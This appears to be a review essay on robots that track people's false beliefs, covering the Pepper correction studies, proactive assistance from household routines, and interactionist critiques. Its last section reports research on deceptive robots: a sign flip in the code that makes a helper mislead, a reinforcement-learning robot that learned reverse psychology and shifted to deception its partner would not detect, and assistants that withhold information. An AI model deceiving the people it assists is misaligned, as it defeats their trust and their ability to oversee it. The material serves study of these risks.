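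Experiments with real participants came in 2025, when Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues had 98 people aged 18 to 64 each work with Pepper at the University of Manchester (*Can You Handle The Truth?*). Each person watched an experimenter put a red, a green and a blue ball into three boxes, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire. While they were out, the experimenter swapped two of the balls. The person came back with a secret order of colours and asked Pepper for the balls in that order, and Pepper pointed to a box each time.

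When people insisted on the wrong box, Pepper explained to the 50 in one group that they were mistaken about where the ball was, and went along with the 48 in the other.

Pepper correctly identified what each person had missed, but only 8 of the 50 people (16%) accepted its correction and got a better result. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 8% and 29%. The other 42 kept their false belief and never fixed the mistake, like the people with the compliant robot.

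Some participants said they were "surprised and suspicious" when Pepper corrected them, and some trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Their doubts were reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the balls have moved, and that Pepper is right 90% of the time about whether they have. After Pepper says they have moved, the chance that it is right is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

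The person should still trust their own memory. If they thought Pepper was right 99% of the time, the answer would rise to 0.84 and they should believe the robot. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether the robot explains how it knows. Several participants said Pepper would have been more convincing if it had explained what might have happened. Hellou and colleagues suggest having Pepper say it saw the experimenter swap the balls while the person was filling in the questionnaire.

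Telling Alice "Bob swapped the tea and coffee while you were out" should therefore work better than telling her "The tea is on the right". The first sentence gives her a reason to doubt her memory, and she can ask Bob about it.

A low acceptance rate also changes when it is worth speaking. Under the earlier rule, a 5-second remark that could save a 60-second search was worth making if the chance that Alice had a mistaken belief that mattered exceeded 1/12. If she believes the robot only 16% of the time, that chance must exceed about 0.52. At the left cupboard, where the chance is 0.72, a remark would take 5 seconds and save her 6.9 on average. The robot should still speak, but the average net saving falls from 38 seconds to about 2.

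However, Alice would probably be easier to convince than these participants. They weren't allowed to look inside the boxes, and the researchers excluded one person who did. Alice can open the other door in a second or two, and even if she ignores the robot at first, when she finds the coffee she may remember what it said. The study is better evidence about cases where checking is difficult or the person has no reason to check.

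Whether Pepper corrected people's mistake or went along with it also made no significant difference to how warm, competent or trustworthy they found it. The differences were between 0.06 and 0.22 standard deviations, and the largest, for competence, favoured the robot that went along with the mistake. There was also no detectable difference in how the two groups rated whether Pepper had taken their initial belief into account (p = 1.0).

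These null results rule out a large benefit but not a modest one. The paper states that the study could detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations with 80% power, but a standard comparison of two groups would need about 250 people in each group for that. With about 50 in each, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.57 standard deviations or more.

The 8 people who accepted the correction gave Pepper higher ratings for moral trust (qualities such as sincerity) than the 42 who rejected it. Hellou and colleagues conclude that successful corrections may increase this kind of trust. But people who already trusted robots could easily have been more willing to accept the correction, and some of the 8 did say they accepted it because they trusted technology in general. The 8 had also just completed the task successfully when they filled in the final questionnaire, which may have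 made them feel better about the robot.

### Help that nobody asked for

Pepper corrected people only after they had disagreed with it. A household robot would often have to step in before anyone had said anything, and people might resent that.

Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016), in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, tested this with 18 people and a PR2, a two-armed research robot. Each person arranged objects on a food tray with the robot in three conditions. In one, the robot helped only when the person said, "Robot, can you help me?" In another, it waited until the person seemed to be delayed or in difficulty. In the third, it helped whenever it could do so without getting in the way. The robot didn't track beliefs in any of them. At the end, people ranked the three:

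| When the robot helped | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever it could | 13 | 1 |
| When asked | 4 | 3 |
| When it detected trouble | 1 | 14 |

Participants described the robot that waited for people to have trouble before helping as "slow", "lazy" and "hesitant". These reactions suggest a problem with *MindHelper*, which rewards a simulated robot for staying silent until a false belief gets in someone's way. People may see a robot that lets them struggle first as unhelpful, even if it then helps correctly.

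Most people preferred the robot they had to ask for help over the one that waited for trouble, although asking was slower. In the task with six objects, people took longer when they had to ask than with either of the other robots, and the type of help accounted for about 19% of the variation in completion times. In the task with four objects, the overall difference wasn't significant (p = 0.12). People also rated the quality of working with the robot they had to ask higher than with the one that waited for trouble, perhaps because it did more of the work. They had it do about half of the actions, while the robot that waited for trouble did little more than the one action that only the robot was allowed to do.

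When asked to choose, 12 people preferred to let the robot take the initiative and 6 preferred to keep control themselves. If people in general were evenly divided, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The ranking is much stronger evidence, but it is about these particular robots. Baraglia and colleagues think the best design for realistic settings might combine robot initiative with requests from the person.

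The experiment's design also made unrequested help easy to like. The robot knew the goal from the start, and the person had a picture of the finished tray. People also had to record each step on a tablet, which gave the robot time to act, and they often did this while it was moving something. A robot that puts a cup on a tray while Alice is busy doesn't interrupt her, but one that tells her about the tea does, and it also tells her that she is wrong. She might like the first kind of help but not the second.

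### Judgements from a screen

The clearest approval of robots that track beliefs has come from people who interacted with them on a screen. In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025), 110 people took part online, each with one version of a simulated robot that was tidying up a ball and a teddy bear. Participants saw where the toys were, then fog covered the scene and the toys changed places. Participants then told the robot whether to start with the object on the left or the right.

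The four versions behaved differently when they reached the first toy:

| What the robot considered | What it did |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | Said that someone had moved the toys, and asked whether to pick this one up or go to the other |
| Beliefs only | Said that someone had switched the toys, then picked this one up |
| Desires only | Picked up the toy at the chosen place and said it was the one the person had suggested |
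| Neither | Went to the place the person had not chosen and picked up the toy there |

Participants rated how well they understood what the robot was doing, how well they could predict it, and how closely its behavior matched their expectations. The researchers combined these ratings into a transparency score. The two versions of the robot that considered beliefs both scored higher than the two that didn't. The version that considered beliefs and desires scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher than the one that considered only desires, and about 1.2 higher than the one that considered neither, which are large effects. The sizes of the other two differences are unclear because the paper reports the same test statistic for comparisons with very different p-values.

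The robot addressed people's beliefs by telling them what had happened, and their desires by asking what they wanted to do next. Adding desires to beliefs made no significant difference to transparency or to how much theory of mind people thought the robot had.

The results for trust were more mixed. People gave the highest trust ratings to the version that considered only beliefs, although Angelopoulos and colleagues had predicted that they would trust the most transparent robot most. On trust in the robot's performance, the beliefs-only version scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the version that considered neither (p = 0.014), and on moral trust it scored about 0.8 higher (p = 0.006). Correcting for the six possible comparisons between the four versions would leave only the difference in moral trust significant.

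The study doesn't show whether people liked the robot's understanding of their beliefs or just its announcement of the swap, because only the two versions that considered beliefs mentioned the swap. A robot that didn't track people's beliefs could have said "These toys have changed places" whenever it found a toy in an unexpected spot, and it might have received the same ratings. One question asked how much the robot had helped people understand changes in the environment, and a robot that never mentioned the change was bound to score badly on it.

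The researchers asked participants for their opinions of the robot. They didn't test what participants believed about the toys before and after the robot spoke, even though the paper's title includes the phrase "mitigate false beliefs".

Other experiments have given people some evidence of a robot's theory of mind and observed their behavior. In an investment game that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, people first watched a robot take the Sally-Anne test. On average, they invested more money in a robot that showed a higher level of theory of mind, although trust didn't differ significantly over the rounds. In *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Romeo, McKenna and colleagues, 2022), people found their way through an online maze with a robot that was neutral, explained its reasoning in technical terms, or mimicked theory of mind. The mimicry affected both people's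 decisions and their trust, even though the robot wasn't really tracking their beliefs. The way a robot speaks can therefore change how people treat it, whether or not it understands them.

Shvo and colleagues had people judge the three filmed scenes with Pepper rather than interact with the robot. In these scenes, Pepper brings Alice a spare charger, tells her that her bowl has moved, and closes the door before Eve can overhear the party plans.

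Going by the rank statistics, there were 80 viewers, of whom 39 rated the belief-tracking robot and 41 rated a comparison robot labelled "ToM-Def". They rated how helpful Pepper was and how well it recognised, predicted and adapted to what people were thinking. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen viewer of the belief-tracking robot gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the comparison robot, counting ties as half. If the robots were equally good, every figure would be about 50%.

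| Scene | Helpful | Recognises thoughts | Predicts thoughts | Adapts to thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 80% | 77% | 73% | 83% |
| Kitchen | 86% | 81% | 74% | 82% |
| Party secret | 78% | 79% | 76% | 80% |

All twelve differences were significant (p < 0.001). The effect sizes for helpfulness were 0.59, 0.73 and 0.57 on the usual scale of −1 to 1. These effects are large and consistent, and they cover both telling someone about a change and acting on it.

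But the researchers had staged the object handling, so viewers never saw Pepper drop the charger or fumble with the door. A robot that handled the objects itself would have to get the same ratings despite its clumsiness. The researchers also recorded Pepper's lines in their own distorted voices because the room had poor acoustics.

More importantly, the viewers weren't the people being helped. Someone who has watched Bob move the bowl knows that Pepper is right, so the correction looks perceptive, but Alice hears only that her memory is mistaken. The kitchen scene, where Pepper corrects Alice out loud, produced the largest advantage in helpfulness of the three scenes. When Pepper corrected people in person at Manchester, 84% rejected what it said, and they rated it no better than a robot that let them make mistakes.

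### Where the outcomes part

The four experiments on belief tracking measured different things, and no row in this table has a clear improvement in more than one column:

| | People | Task performance | Corrected beliefs | Impression of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buehler and colleagues | 14, in person | Fewer errors with messages | Suggested by shorter runs of errors | 7 reported high acceptance, 3 medium, 3 were undecided and 1 did not accept the messages |
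| Hellou and colleagues (2025) | 98, in person | Better only for those who accepted the correction | 8 of 50 | No significant difference |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | 110, online | Not measured | Not measured | More transparent, mixed results for trust |
| Shvo and colleagues | 80, watching videos | Not measured with people | Not measured with people | More helpful in all three scenes |

The acceptance ratings in the first row come from questions about whether the messages were annoying or too frequent. They show that most people tolerated the messages, but because there was no comparison robot, they don't show that the messages made people like the robot more.

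The two studies partly agree that people perform better once their beliefs are corrected. The sushi makers recovered sooner from their mistakes when they got the right information, and the people who believed Pepper went on to find the right balls. So the problem in the second study was that some people didn't believe what the robot told them. Most earlier tests miss this problem because their simulated people believe any truthful message. If people reject some of a robot's corrections, the time it saves them will fall roughly in proportion to the share they reject.

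The impression ratings are a poor guide to the other two outcomes. Pepper received similar ratings whether it tried to correct people or let them fail, and people preferred the tray robot they had to ask over a faster one. A company that tuned its robot for good reviews could end up with one that agrees with Alice's mistaken belief about the tea. High ratings from online participants and video viewers don't remove this worry, because those people never had to give up a belief of their own to get something they wanted.

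Differences between the comparison robots may also explain part of the split. Going along with what someone says can seem polite, so the compliant Pepper was a strong competitor. The simulated robot that ignored both beliefs and desires asked people which toy to start with and then went to the other one, so people would probably have preferred almost any alternative.

None of these experiments took place in a home or a care setting, or was designed for people with memory loss. Hellou and colleagues give the care of older people as one reason for their 2023 work, with the example of a robot that keeps track of a patient's medication and stops the patient taking the wrong one. Unlike Alice, that patient may have moved the pills personally and then forgotten, so a robot that tracks only what people have seen would conclude that the patient knows where they are. If the robot did notice the mistake,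 it would have to persuade someone who clearly remembers otherwise, which Pepper usually failed to do even when only a coloured ball was at stake.

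## Whether a robot can help without inferring beliefs

Most people rejected Pepper's corrections, so inferring beliefs may be the wrong place to start. Some argue that people seldom understand each other this way, and a robot could also get Alice her tea by simpler means.

### The case against mind-reading

Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, starts with two people passing in a hallway. One raises a hand and moves it from side to side. On the usual account, the other recognises a wave, infers an intention to greet, and chooses a reply. Jung finds three assumptions in this account:

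- Meaning starts in hidden mental states and travels outwards into behaviour.
- An observer has to infer those states to understand the behaviour.
- The behaviour and its context already contain everything the observer needs.

Jung sees this picture in the false-belief task. The child watches Maxi's story without interacting with him and has to infer what he believes.

Jung argues that in everyday life, people mostly settle what an action means by responding to it. For example, a raised hand becomes a greeting when the other person treats it as one. This view draws on conversation analysis, which studies how people organise their talk, and on participatory sense-making, the theory that people make sense of a situation through the interaction itself.

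Jung therefore wants robots to learn what action would plausibly come next, keep an interaction going, and repair it when it goes wrong. A robot should treat each action partly as a test of what is going on, and adjust if the person doesn't respond as expected. Jung's examples include language models, which produce sensible replies by predicting plausible next actions, and a planner for self-driving cars by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues. The second example is weaker than it looks, because the planner treats the other driver as maximising a reward learned from recorded driving, which is close to goal inference.

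Jung credits theory of mind with major advances and does not want to abandon it, but worries that robots built on it will plateau in the social situations they can handle.

### The swap Alice never saw

Suppose a robot follows this proposal and keeps no estimate of Alice's beliefs. She opens the left cupboard, which now holds coffee. People who open a coffee cupboard usually make coffee, so the robot gets out a filter. Alice says she wants tea, and the robot passes her the tea. With two jars, one wrong move is acceptable, and even a robot that tracks beliefs should treat its first move as a test when it is only 74% sure she wants tea.

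This works because Alice notices the mistake in time. The swap happened outside her interaction with the robot, so nothing seems wrong until she sees the jar. But if the robot salted the pasta water while she was out, she will add more salt, and neither of them will have a reason to correct anything until dinner. To warn her beforehand, the robot has to combine its memory of the change with the fact that she was away, which is already a simple estimate of what she believes.

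An interaction can go smoothly without helping the person. The Pepper robot that went along with people's mistakes in Manchester caused no friction, but those people never found the right ball. A robot that learned mainly to sustain coordination might also go along with mistakes, since agreeing with someone rarely upsets their expectations.

Bohl and van den Bos (2012), in *Toward an integrative account of social cognition*, had already objected that theories of this kind over-emphasise honest, smooth and cooperative encounters. They also pointed out that people can't perceive thoughts that others don't express, and Alice's belief about the tea is one of those. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2013), in *Enactivism is not interactionism*, replied that breakdowns and recoveries are central to their theory of participatory sense-making. But they also denied ever claiming that interaction explains all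 social understanding. They hold that it is necessary in some cases, and that people also reason about each other's minds. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) states the theory with the same limit. The theory doesn't rule out inferring Alice's beliefs, and doing so seems useful when only the robot can foresee a breakdown.

Conversation analysis gives even less reason to ignore who knows what. *Epistemics* (Heritage, 2026) describes how speakers choose their words according to what they think the listener knows, such as choosing between "Mary" and "the woman who drives the white BMW". *Epistemic Status* (Heritage, 2026) sets out a 1977 classification that separates events known to only one speaker from events known to both, with a further class for disputable events. The robot knows about the swap and Alice doesn't. If she hears about it and doesn't believe it, it becomes disputable, as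 it did in Manchester.

Some conversation analysts reject this approach. *Epistemic status and the recognizability of social actions* (2016) objects that it is unclear how people recognise who knows more in a particular case. A robot faces the same problem, and can partly solve it by keeping a record of what Alice could have seen.

A middle position is for the robot to keep a record of what each person saw, which takes little computation, and reason about it only when something depends on it. This resembles a psychological account described by Juneja and colleagues, in which people have a fast, automatic system for tracking something like beliefs and a slower one for deliberate reasoning. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports being selective. It notes that very simple automata can produce cooperation and conflict without any theory of mind,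 and that reasoning about what others think you think helps in unpredictable negotiations but isn't worth the effort in simpler ones.

For now, Jung's proposal would also be harder to build. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026), which is sympathetic to such theories, concedes that ideas like sense-making are difficult to model, measure or program.

### Four simpler robots

A designer might also skip beliefs for practical reasons. Here is how four simpler robots would do in three situations, next to a belief tracker that works as intended:

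| What the robot does | Alice missed the swap and wants tea | Alice watched the swap, went out and came back for coffee | The robot salted the water while Alice was out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what she wants | Gets her the tea | Gets her the coffee after a needless question | Learns that she is making pasta, and she adds more salt |
| Announces every change | Tells her about the swap | Tells her what she already knows | Tells her about the salt |
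| Puts things back | She finds the tea | She finds tea where she expected coffee | Can't take the salt out |
| Fetches what she usually needs | Has the tea ready, if this is her usual time | Has the tea ready, if this is her usual time for it | Does nothing about the salt |
| Tracks her beliefs | Tells her or gets the tea | Leaves her alone | Tells her about the salt |

Asking the person about their goal is the closest substitute for inferring their beliefs. If the robot asks Alice "What are you looking for?", she will say "tea" whatever she believes about the cupboards, and the robot can then use its own map to find it. If it asked where the tea was, she would say the left cupboard, which would be sincere but wrong. Asking "Did you see Bob swap the jars?" would tell her about the swap.

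*Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023) measured how much asking helps. The system predicts which objects a person will move in the next half hour, and it can ask questions such as whether the person will have cereal today. It asks only when the expected reduction in uncertainty is large enough, which was the case for about 18% of predictions. Asking raised the F1 score from 0.57 to 0.60, and from 0.43 to 0.49 for objects used at irregular times.

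That is a small gain for a lot of questions. If the robot makes a prediction every ten minutes over an 18-hour day, asking 18% of the time comes to about 19 questions. At 5 seconds each, they would have to save Alice more than a minute and a half of searching a day to make up for the time she spends answering. The simulated residents always answered correctly, but the robot still misread some answers. When it learned that someone wouldn't be having cereal, it sometimes predicted oatmeal, although the person was about to do something else.

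Asking also requires the robot to know when to ask. Someone about to salt the water twice gives no sign of needing help.

A robot that announces every change doesn't have to work out what Alice saw or wants. If only the jars have moved and she is free to listen, this helps her as much as a robot that tracks her beliefs would. If 20 things have moved, she has to listen for 100 seconds to avoid a 60-second search. She may also find the announcements rude, since Heritage describes a general norm against telling people what they already know. A list on a screen would take none of her time until she looked at it, but a person with a false belief has no reason to look. Announcements can also reach the wrong person, as with Eve and the party. The robot could announce only what changed while Alice was out, but it would then have to track what she saw.

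The big advantage of putting things back is that Alice doesn't have to believe the robot. She opens the left cupboard and finds the tea. This might suit people with memory loss particularly well. But Bob may have moved the jars because the left cupboard leaks, and if Alice watched him do it, putting them back makes her true belief false. The robot can avoid this if everything in the house has one agreed place, but it will then overrule people all day.

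Making changes visible is gentler. With glass doors, or labels that the robot keeps up to date, Alice sees the coffee before she reaches for it, and so does Bob's guest, who has no belief about the tea. For two cupboards, glass doors would probably serve Alice better than a robot with theory of mind. Glass doors can't show that water is salted, though, and people miss things in plain view.

### Learning the household's routine

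If Alice has tea at four every day, the robot can put it on the counter at 3:55, whatever she believes about the cupboards. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (Patel and Chernova, 2022) presents a system that helps in this way without watching the person. It represents the home as a graph linking each object to its location. A neural network uses the current graph and the time of day to predict the graph ten minutes later, and the system feeds each prediction back in to predict further ahead.

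Patel and Chernova tested it on five simulated households with 108 objects each, using schedules and action scripts from crowd workers. After 50 days of observation, these were the results over half-hour windows for the objects that the resident went on to use:

| Method | Right place | Wrong place | Not moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object locations by time of day | 29.4% | 15.3% | 55.3% |
| Patel and Chernova's system | 40.5% | 3.8% | 55.7% |

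The new system makes far fewer mistakes, and it beat the older methods after as little as five days of observation. It still misses more than half of what people need, mostly because it leaves things alone when a routine is irregular.

The robot also moves 0.8% of the objects that the resident doesn't use, which adds up because a house has many such objects. Suppose Alice uses 5 of the 108 objects in half an hour. On average, the robot will put 2.0 of them in the right place and 0.2 in the wrong place, and will move 0.8 objects she doesn't need, so about a third of its moves are mistakes. If Alice is in another room, she doesn't see these changes, so the robot is doing to her what Bob did. Even a correct move can mislead her, if she goes to the cupboard for tea that the robot has already put on the counter. The simulated residents never reacted to the robot, and Patel and Chernova left a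 user study for later.

Routines are more useful in combination with beliefs. The tea calculation started from an even chance of tea or coffee. Suppose the robot knows that Alice has tea nine times out of ten at this hour, but wrongly assumes that she knows about the swap. When she opens the left cupboard, the chance of tea comes out as

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5,

instead of 0.1. Knowing her habits makes the mistake less bad, but the robot still can't tell which drink she wants.

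### Watching people at home

A belief tracker needs a record of where each person was and which way they were facing whenever something moved. To account for Bob's text about the tea, it would also have to read messages. The record would also include guests who never agreed to be tracked.

A robot needs less information to learn routines. Patel and Chernova tracked only objects, partly because a robot can't easily keep someone in view all day. With the later system, Patel and colleagues measured how much this limits performance. F1 was 0.52 from objects alone and 0.57 when the robot also knew what the person was doing. Knowing this only 75% of the time still gave most of the improvement. However, tracking only objects doesn't protect privacy very well. The simulated routines include showering, taking medication and leaving home, and the movement of objects such as a towel or a pill bottle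 reveals them.

The tea calculation shows roughly how much belief tracking depends on watching people. If the robot doesn't watch the doorway, it may have to set q at 0.5. The chance that Alice wants tea is then 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the robot can't use her choice of cupboard to work out whether she wants tea, and would have to ask her. A household that dislikes cameras can therefore have the robot watch less and ask more. It could also have the robot delete its images and keep only the maps of what each person believes, but those maps still show who was out and what the others did meanwhile.

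### Exploiting what someone has missed

A robot that knows what Alice has missed could use that knowledge against her. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that only a small change would make a helpful robot do this. In their experiment, one small humanoid robot knew which of two buttons was correct, and a second robot, standing in for a person, did not. The first robot predicted where the second was heading, scored how good the outcome would be for the second robot, and pointed to the correct button if the second was heading for the wrong one.

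Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the line of code that chose the score. When the score was the helper's own outcome, the helper went to the correct button itself. When they put a minus sign in front of the other robot's outcome, the helper pointed to the wrong button if the other robot was heading for the correct one, and did nothing if the other robot was already heading for the wrong one.

A home robot may be more dangerous when it does nothing than when it actively misleads someone. Suppose a grocery company supplies Alice's robot, and Bob has moved the spare tea to the garage. Alice thinks they have run out and orders more. The company profits if the robot keeps quiet, and a rule against lying would not prevent this. Distrusting the robot wouldn't protect Alice either, although it might if the robot told her to look in the wrong place.

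Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They doubted that this would stop determined designers or hackers, and called for legislation.

Deception can also arise when nobody intends it. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulated part of the card game Cheat, in which an opponent puts cards face down and may lie about them. A robot advised its human partner whether to challenge. The robot knew whether the opponent was lying, but the partner didn't know the robot had this information. A robot rewarded only for the team's results learned to use reverse psychology on a partner who distrusted it, giving false advice so that the partner would do the opposite.

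Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding the partner's trust to the reward. The partner tends to discover reverse psychology when the opponent is lying, because the partner challenges and sees the cards. When the opponent is honest, the partner doesn't challenge, so the cards stay face down.

| What the robot's reward includes | Correct decisions when trust is low | Reverse psychology, opponent lying | Reverse psychology, opponent honest |
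|---|---|---|---|
| Team results | 73% | 3,484 times | 454 times |
| Team results, and trust at all times | 54% | 1,338 times | 1,547 times |
| Team results, and trust only when it is low | 42% | 192 times | 1,468 times |

Yu and colleagues consider the last version the best balance. Overall, it deceives less than half as often as the first version, but undetected deceptions more than tripled. Because the reward protects trust rather than honesty, the robot learned to deceive its partner where the partner wouldn't find out. When trust was low, the partner also did worse than with random advice, which gave 53%.

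The last version's reward has another flaw. Trust runs from 0 to 1, and the robot receives a bonus equal to the trust level only while that level is below 0.5. It gets 0.49 at a trust of 0.49 and nothing at 0.51, so the reward encourages it to keep trust just under 0.5. This may have happened. The partner was right 63% of the time overall, 42% at low trust and 72% at high trust, which implies that about 30% of decisions came at low trust. The same calculation gives about 12% for the version that always rewarded trust. Bad advice at low trust could also explain the difference. These results all come from simulation, and real people who distrust a robot may ignore it, in which case reverse psychology would not work.

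Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person it helps sometimes does best by giving them less information. One reason is to learn the person's preferences. For example, a robot might cover the date on some stale coffee to find out whether Alice would prefer coffee to tea if the coffee were fresh. Emmons and colleagues also prove that this reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they prefer, so letting Alice state her wishes guards against this kind of concealment as well as making it easier to help her.

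Their definition covers only cases where the assistant could have given more information with otherwise identical effects. Mentioning a harmless change would have taken 5 seconds of Alice's time, so a robot that doesn't mention it is not hiding anything in this sense. They also show that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs when it withholds information, though she will be less certain.

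A household robot should therefore follow a rule, known to Alice, about when to keep quiet, and should answer truthfully when she asks what she has missed. It could also log every time it thought she was wrong and said nothing. That log would expose the robot that let her buy more tea, unless the robot's maker had tampered with the log. It would also be a detailed record of her absences and mistakes, which she might not want Bob to read.
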